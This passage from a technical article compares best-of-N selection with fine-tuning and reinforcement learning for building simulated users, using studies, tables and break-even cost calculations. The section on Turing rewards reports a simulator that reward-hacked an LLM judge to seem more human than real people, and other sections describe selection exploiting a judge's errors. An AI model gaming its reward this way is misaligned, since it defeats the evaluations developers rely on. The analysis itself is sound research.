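| UserLM-2.0, with reinforcement learning | 46.2% | 2.2 | $0.11 |

The averages make hard tasks look easier than they are. When the user's goal had seven parts, only about 3% of UserLM-2.0-SFT's conversations were usable, so each usable one would take about 33 attempts. Getting one usable conversation for every task in the test set would take roughly 10 attempts per task, not 3.6. These figures also aren't directly comparable with persona match, because the joint standard measures something different. Still, a search is practical at tens of attempts and usually impractical at tens of thousands.

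Tennenholtz and colleagues do not appear to have tried selecting from the prompted simulator's outputs. The simulator's persona match was already 0.96, so a judge could have improved adherence only slightly. The developer could instead select for fidelity, for example by keeping conversations in which the user reveals requirements gradually. The results for GPT-5.6-Sol suggest that this would require generating many conversations for each one kept. For goals with six or seven parts, the share of its conversations that were usable rounds to zero.

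#### The judge that selected and the judge that graded

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the targets and graded adherence. The paper describes the grader as independent but doesn't name the model that did the selecting. If Gemini also did the selecting, the optimizer's curse would inflate selection's scores, and the true gap between selection and fine-tuning would be even wider. The regrading by GPT-5.6 could have settled this, but it left out the selected conversations. Most of the improvement was probably real, because embedding similarity rose from 0.08 to 0.28 as N went from 16 to 512, nearly as much as persona match.

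The judge may also have overlooked good conversations. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, show how large this loss can be when the generator already knows the task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a writing task and information about a user, sampled many answers, and compared ways of choosing the one closest to what that user had written. They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order. When they chose by ROUGE-L itself, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but with the best of four general-purpose reward models, results levelled off almost at once.

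Part of that difference is automatic, because answers picked by the same score used to grade them will always look good. But Ma and colleagues also trained a small scoring model to pick answers, with at most 30 million parameters, and it chose better answers than any of the four reward models on each of nine datasets. Its choices also scored better on a second measure of overlap that was not used in its training. The candidates therefore contained better matches than the general reward models found.

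The same could be true of the WildChat test. A person could check by reading all 512 candidates for a few targets. If the candidates include good matches, the developer needs a better judge; if not, a better generator.

### Tests in which selection did better

Selection has beaten fine-tuning on other tasks, mostly ones where the generator produces the target behaviour fairly often. Quamar and colleagues compared STARS, their method of selecting short blocks of text, with supervised fine-tuning on the task of writing positive film reviews. GPT-4.1 judged each method's outputs against ordinary samples from the model. STARS had a higher win rate than fine-tuning with all four models tested, by 8.7 to 14.9 percentage points. Best-of-N did about as well as STARS on this task, so it would probably have beaten fine-tuning too.

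STARS also beat DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, at giving helpful and harmless answers. The margins in the two highlighted cases were only 3.3 and 4.3 points, which could be due to chance with 300 prompts.

In the same paper, however, fine-tuning did better than selection when Quamar and colleagues compared small models with the much larger Llama-405B. With best-of-N selection, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B won 45.0% of comparisons, and with STARS it won 48.5%. Without selection, the fine-tuned version won 65.8% and the version trained with DPO won 69.3%. Their claim that selection beats fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the task and the opposing model.

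*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to selecting for a persona with an LLM judge. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model replied to people asking for advice on Reddit. Gemma-4-31B scored the replies for quality, from 1 to 7, and for persona closeness, which measures how closely a reply's mix of comfort and challenge matches that of a real human reply. A persona closeness of zero is a perfect match, and more negative scores are worse.

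For selection, Gemma picked the best of 64 replies to each of 256 posts. For training, Gemma's scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each measure. A second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, then graded the results of both methods:

| | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, best-of-64 | 5.09 | 6.04 | 5.05 | 5.58 |
| Quality, training | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.05 | 5.46 |
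| Persona closeness, best-of-64 | −1.74 | −0.94 | −1.87 | −1.65 |
| Persona closeness, training | −1.75 | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.73 |

In Qwen's scores, selection beat training by only 0.12 points on quality and 0.08 on persona closeness. Gemma's scores exaggerate the advantage, putting selection 0.56 points ahead on quality, more than four times the lead in Qwen's scores. When Qwen did the scoring, selection kept 56% of its gain in quality and 28% of its gain in persona closeness, while training kept all of its gain in quality and about 63% of its gain in persona closeness. In this test, selection therefore exploited the judge's errors more than training did.

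The comparison favours selection in two ways. When choosing for persona closeness, Gemma had access to the human reply, which the trained model never had and a developer would not have for a new post. Selection also needs 64 replies for every post, while the trained model generates only one. Each training result comes from a single run, so a lead of 0.08 may not hold if the training is repeated.

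Kumar and colleagues also found a weakness in fine-tuning on human examples. Models trained to imitate Reddit replies used a wider range of personas, but they also picked up bad habits, and their challenges often turned cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons. Copying people's flaws would be an advantage in a simulated customer, but it is a problem in an advisor, and selecting outputs from the original model avoids it.

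But selection had trouble with the rarer persona here too. At least one of six replies from the original model took the right approach for 97.2% of posts that called for comfort, but for only 7.9% of those that called for a constructive challenge. In a smaller test on 77 posts, specifying the desired levels of comfort and challenge in the prompt raised the latter figure to 21.7% without any training.

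## Combining selection with training

A developer can also combine selection with training by selecting outputs once and training the generator on them, by prompting or training the generator first so that more of its outputs already match the target behaviour, or by using the judge's scores as a reward during training. Each option uses extra computation up front to reduce the computation needed for each later output, so it lowers the total only if the developer needs enough outputs.

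### Training on the selected outputs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the judge only before training:

1. Sample many candidates from the generator.
2. Have the judge score them, and keep those above a pass mark.
3. Fine-tune the generator on the kept outputs.
4. Use the new generator alone, without the judge.

At a match rate of 0.02, collecting 5,000 training examples with an exact judge takes 250,000 candidates on average. If training works perfectly, getting a matching customer then takes one conversation instead of about 50.

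The new generator will still miss the target sometimes. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) note that fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so every output that was possible before remains possible. They also prove that, for some rules, no practical model that writes one token at a time can exactly match the distribution of the original model's outputs that satisfy the rule. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In it, a generator writes a puzzle and a guessed solution, and a checker keeps only the correct pairs. A model that exactly matched the distribution of kept pairs would give a puzzle a positive probability only if it had a solution, so computing that probability would quickly show whether the puzzle is solvable.

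For a target like impatience, the judge's mistakes matter more than this limit. A generator that learns the kept outputs perfectly also reproduces their false positives. With the earlier judge of threats to cancel, its outputs would match the target only 15% of the time. But if the judge always gives the same text the same verdict, it will accept everything this generator writes, so running it again will remove none of the false positives. In Zhou's experiments with a real judge, training raised approval but not accuracy. The developer therefore needs to check the kept outputs before training on them.

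#### Best-of-N distillation

Best-of-N distillation trains a generator to write in one attempt what best-of-N would have selected. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the winners. Reinforcement learning offers another, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, describe. Write C(y) for the share of the generator's own answers to the same prompt that y outscores. If no two outputs tie and each one is rare, best-of-N returns y with probability

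> N × G(y) × C(y)^(N − 1)

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. The optimal distribution is proportional to G(y) × e^(reward/β). If the reward is log C(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), or 1/15 for best-of-16, this becomes G(y) × C(y)^(N − 1), which is the best-of-N distribution.

With perfect training, one sample would then be as good as the best of 16 but would have the same faults. In the earlier model of a judge that rewards an irrelevant feature, every customer would be 0.79 standard deviations above average on that feature. With ordinary best-of-N, the developer could reduce this shift by choosing a smaller N, but after distillation they would have to return to the old generator or retrain.

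Selecting again with the same judge makes the problem worse. One distilled output ranks below v with probability v^16, so the best of 16 distilled outputs ranks below v with probability (v^16)^16, or v^256. This is equivalent to selecting the best of 256 outputs from before distillation, although the developer draws only 16 samples in the second round. In the version of the model where the feature does harm, quality peaked at an N of about 50, so this second round would lower it.

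#### Selecting with information the generator won't have

Selection before training can use information that won't be available after training. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, had models answer a prompt, look at a reference answer, propose principles for improving their answer, and revise it accordingly. They kept the revision most similar to the reference answer and dropped prompts where no revision was an improvement. Then they trained the model on the principles and revisions and repeated the process. Over several rounds, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 8% to 10% before levelling off. The trained models no longer needed the reference answers.

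For a simulated customer, the reference could be the real customer's next message in a log. But the customer could have written many other things, and choosing by similarity to that message penalises equally realistic alternatives.

Training on selected conversations can also bring back look-ahead bias. Suppose the developer keeps only the recommender conversations that end in a purchase and trains a customer simulator on them. The selection was correct for the agent that took part, but the simulator will learn to buy whatever any agent recommends.

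### Raising the match rate before selecting

The reverse order keeps the judge or checker in use but gives it better candidates. Kim and colleagues' method from 2024, GUARD, works in three steps:

1. Prompt the generator to satisfy the rule.
2. Starting from the prompted model's behaviour, train a copy of the generator to approximate the original, unprompted generator's exact conditional distribution.
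3. Sample from the trained copy until an output passes the check.

They tested it on two rare targets, using a keyword search for the first and a trained sentiment scorer for the second:

| Target | Acceptance rate, original generator | Acceptance rate, GUARD | Average draws per kept output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 30 tokens containing "amazing", Gemma-2B | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 before, 2.4 after |
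| Story with a negative opening and a very positive ending, GPT-2 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 before, 3.3 after |

Every kept output passes the check, although a faulty check would still let through false positives.

Training on filtered samples from the original generator worked less well than GUARD's training. With a budget of 800,000 samples, an acceptance rate of 0.23% left only about 1,840 training examples, and progress stalled. GUARD's training instead draws samples from the copy as it improves, so a growing share of them pass. It weights each passing sample by its probability under the original generator divided by its probability under the copy, so outputs that the copy already writes too often count for less.

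#### What rejection cannot repair

The final check removes outputs that break the rule, but it doesn't correct the mixture of those that pass. Kim and colleagues prove that

> divergence of the trained copy = divergence of the kept outputs − log(acceptance rate)

where both divergences are KL divergences measured from the exact conditional distribution. Take the customers who ask for a manager, whose correct mixture is 60% polite, 30% curt and 10% in capitals. Suppose a trained copy asks for a manager half the time, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. The divergence of the kept outputs is 0.10 nats, and −log(0.5) is 0.69, which gives a total of 0.80 before rounding. Drawing more samples will not reduce the 0.10. Training that reduces the total lowers the limit on both the distortion and the cost.

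If the developer knows both models' probabilities, they can correct the mixture by accepting all the curt and capitalised requests but only 37.5% of the polite ones. This doubles the average number of draws from 2 to 4. Kim and colleagues tried two more general samplers that approach the exact distribution, but both needed more computation than plain rejection, and one converged very slowly.

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the outputs less varied. In the "amazing" test, the average similarity between outputs was 0.365 for the exact distribution, 0.372 for GUARD and 0.488 for prompting followed by rejection. The prompted model also tended to put the word near the beginning, and in the story test its stories turned positive too early. A simulated customer prompted to be impatient may be impatient from the first message, whereas a real customer would lose patience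 gradually. Prompting is still the easiest way to raise the match rate, but the developer should compare the kept outputs with real conversations or a sample of unprompted matches.

#### Training for later selection

Balashankar and colleagues train a model for use with best-of-N. Ordinary training is meant to improve a single answer, but with best-of-N a few poor answers do no harm as long as one is very good. Their method replaces each score with C(y), which puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1. This removes the differences between prompts that made some judges in Landesberg's tests look better than they were. The method then transforms C(y) to suit the planned selection method and uses the result as the reward.

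This raised the win rate after selection by 3% to 8% compared with other training methods, in tests that also covered worst-of-N, which is used to study attacks on a model. The gain matters more for an assistant that should give the best possible answer than for simulating a representative group of customers.

#### Resampling only when a turn repeats

A trained user simulator may need very little selection. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes a simulator from May 2026 that sometimes repeats its previous message. When this happens, the program resamples the message at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. The temperature starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.05 with each attempt, up to 1.0. An LLM judge doesn't have to score the other messages.

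In a study with 283 participants, people preferred an assistant trained with the simulator to the untrained assistant 58% of the time, compared with only 51% for an assistant trained with a prompted simulator. The study did not test the simulator without resampling, so the benefit may come entirely from fine-tuning on real messages.

A broader filter against repetition could make a simulator less realistic, because real users often repeat themselves. The check should catch copied messages without removing every restated request.

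### Using the judge as a reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, put the judge inside the training loop. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real people's messages, then trained it further as follows:

1. Give the simulator a real conversation up to the user's next message, together with some of that person's earlier conversations and a short persona based on them.
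2. Sample four candidate messages.
3. Show a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, each candidate beside the real message in random order, and ask which one the person wrote. A score of 1 means that the real message looks more human, and 7 means that the candidate does.
4. Convert the score s into a reward of (min(s, 5) − 1)/6.
5. Make candidates with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

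The judge compares four candidates, much as in best-of-4, but training uses the result to update the model's weights. The chat experiment required about 50,000 judgments during training (4,174 examples, four candidates each, three passes through the data), but using the finished simulator requires none.

The persona comes from other conversations, so the current agent's behaviour can't influence it. This avoids a common source of look-ahead bias. But the judge needs a real message for comparison, so the method can train only on contexts from existing logs, not on conversations with a new agent.

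#### Results and reward hacking

In a human test, 360 participants read a person's earlier messages and then chose between a real reply and a simulated one. This is how often they chose the simulated reply:

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

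The margins of error are about five or six points. Wang and colleagues treat 57% as the best chat result, but perfect imitation would score 50%. At 57%, people slightly tended to find the simulated replies more human than the real ones.

Wang and colleagues capped the score at 5 because they had seen this kind of reward hacking in early experiments. Even with the cap, the training rewards the simulator for seeming more human than the person it imitates, since a score of 5 earns a reward of 0.67, while a score of 4, which means that the judge can't choose, earns 0.5. A cap of 4 would remove this incentive. The training also penalises replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one, which removes another easy way to influence a judge.

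Other evidence also suggests that the Turing reward helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, was less able to distinguish these replies from real ones than replies from the other trained simulators. It was also usually better than the human participants at spotting the real reply, so a score near 50% in the human test may partly reflect how hard the task was for people. On 100 users from a set of task-oriented dialogues, which are closer to customer service, Sonnet's average score rose from 3.27 with fine-tuning alone to 3.86 with the Turing reward. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the simulated users still completed their tasks.

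Gul and colleagues' reward for naturalness had the opposite effect. The cap and the length penalty may explain part of the difference, but the two projects also measured realism differently. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, so a developer using this method needs a separate test of realism.

### When training pays for itself

The break-even point is the number of outputs at which training has saved as much as it cost:

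> break-even = training cost / (cost per output with selection − cost per output after training)

Tennenholtz and colleagues trained their WildChat simulators for 3,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 192,000 examples in total. Assume that training on one example costs as much as three model calls, which makes 576,000 calls. By the study's own counts, selecting from 512 conversations takes 1,817.6 calls and the fine-tuned simulator takes 6. Training therefore pays for itself after

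> 576,000 / (1,817.6 − 6) = 318 conversations

or roughly 320. For 100 conversations, selection would be cheaper. For 10,000, it would take about 18.2 million calls, compared with 636,000 for fine-tuning, including the training.

The three calls per example are an assumption and don't come from the study. They are loosely based on the rule of thumb that training on a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. But an example is a whole conversation, while a call produces one message. If training on an example took as much computation as 18 calls, the break-even point would be about 1,900 conversations.

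The calculation also leaves out labelling, as well as the agent's and judge's calls. And it charges all the training to the fine-tuned simulator, although the study's selection method used a trained simulator too. Here is how those choices change the result, at three calls per training example and one per label:

| Costs charged to fine-tuning | Calls counted per conversation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
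| Training | Simulator only | 318 |
| Training and labelling | Simulator only | 424 |
| Training and labelling | Simulator, agent and judge | 186 |
| Labelling only, because both simulators need training | Simulator, agent and judge | 47 |

The first three rows apply to a developer who already has a usable generator, and the last applies to one who would have to train a simulator anyway. All four rows assume equally good outputs, although the fine-tuned simulator matched its targets far better than selection did. They also count a call to a large labelling model the same as a call to the simulator, which probably understates the compute needed for labelling.

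#### The match rate

Matching conversations were extremely rare in that study. When they are more common, selection takes fewer calls per match, so the developer must collect more matches before training saves calls overall. Suppose training takes 576,000 calls and raises the match rate to 0.5, and the developer keeps using the judge afterwards. Each conversation takes 11 calls (five from the customer, five from the agent and one from the judge).

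| Match rate before training | Calls saved per matching conversation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 105,000 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 17,500 |
| 0.02 | 528 | 1,090 |
| 0.002 | 5,478 | 105 |

A good prompt can change whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. If it raises the match rate from 0.02 to 0.2, the break-even point rises from about 1,090 customers to 17,500, which many developers will never reach.

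GUARD's sampling budgets give a similar result. Training on the "amazing" target used 800,000 samples and saved about 432 per output, so it would save as many samples as it used after about 1,850 outputs. For the story target, with a budget of 1.5 million samples, this would take about 7,600 outputs. These estimates count only the samples, not the computation needed to update the model.

#### Changing targets

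Whether training is worthwhile depends as much on how often the target changes as on the total number of outputs. Suppose the developer needs ten customers for each of 500 personas, at a match rate of 0.02. Training a separate generator for each persona would be wasteful, because ten is far below the break-even point of 1,090. But one generator trained with conditioned fine-tuning could serve all 500 personas, and the total of 5,000 customers is more than four times the break-even point.

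This works only if the training data covers the personas. If a new target is unlike anything in the logs, the developer will need new data and another training run, whereas selection needs only a new judge prompt. Changing the agent can also require retraining if the old agent influenced the labels.

#### Access to the weights

A developer with only API access to a model may not be able to train it, which leaves prompting and selection. They could still train an open model on real logs or on selected outputs from the original model.

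By Gul and colleagues' figures, each usable conversation costs about $2.05 less with their fine-tuned simulator than with prompted GPT-5.6-Sol. The 14-billion-parameter model in the repetition-checking simulator took 120 GPU-hours to train. If training a replacement took as long, it would cost $240 at $2 per GPU-hour, which the developer would recover after about 117 usable conversations. Preparing the data and fixing failed training runs would add to this, and for a small project the developer's time could easily cost more than the computation.
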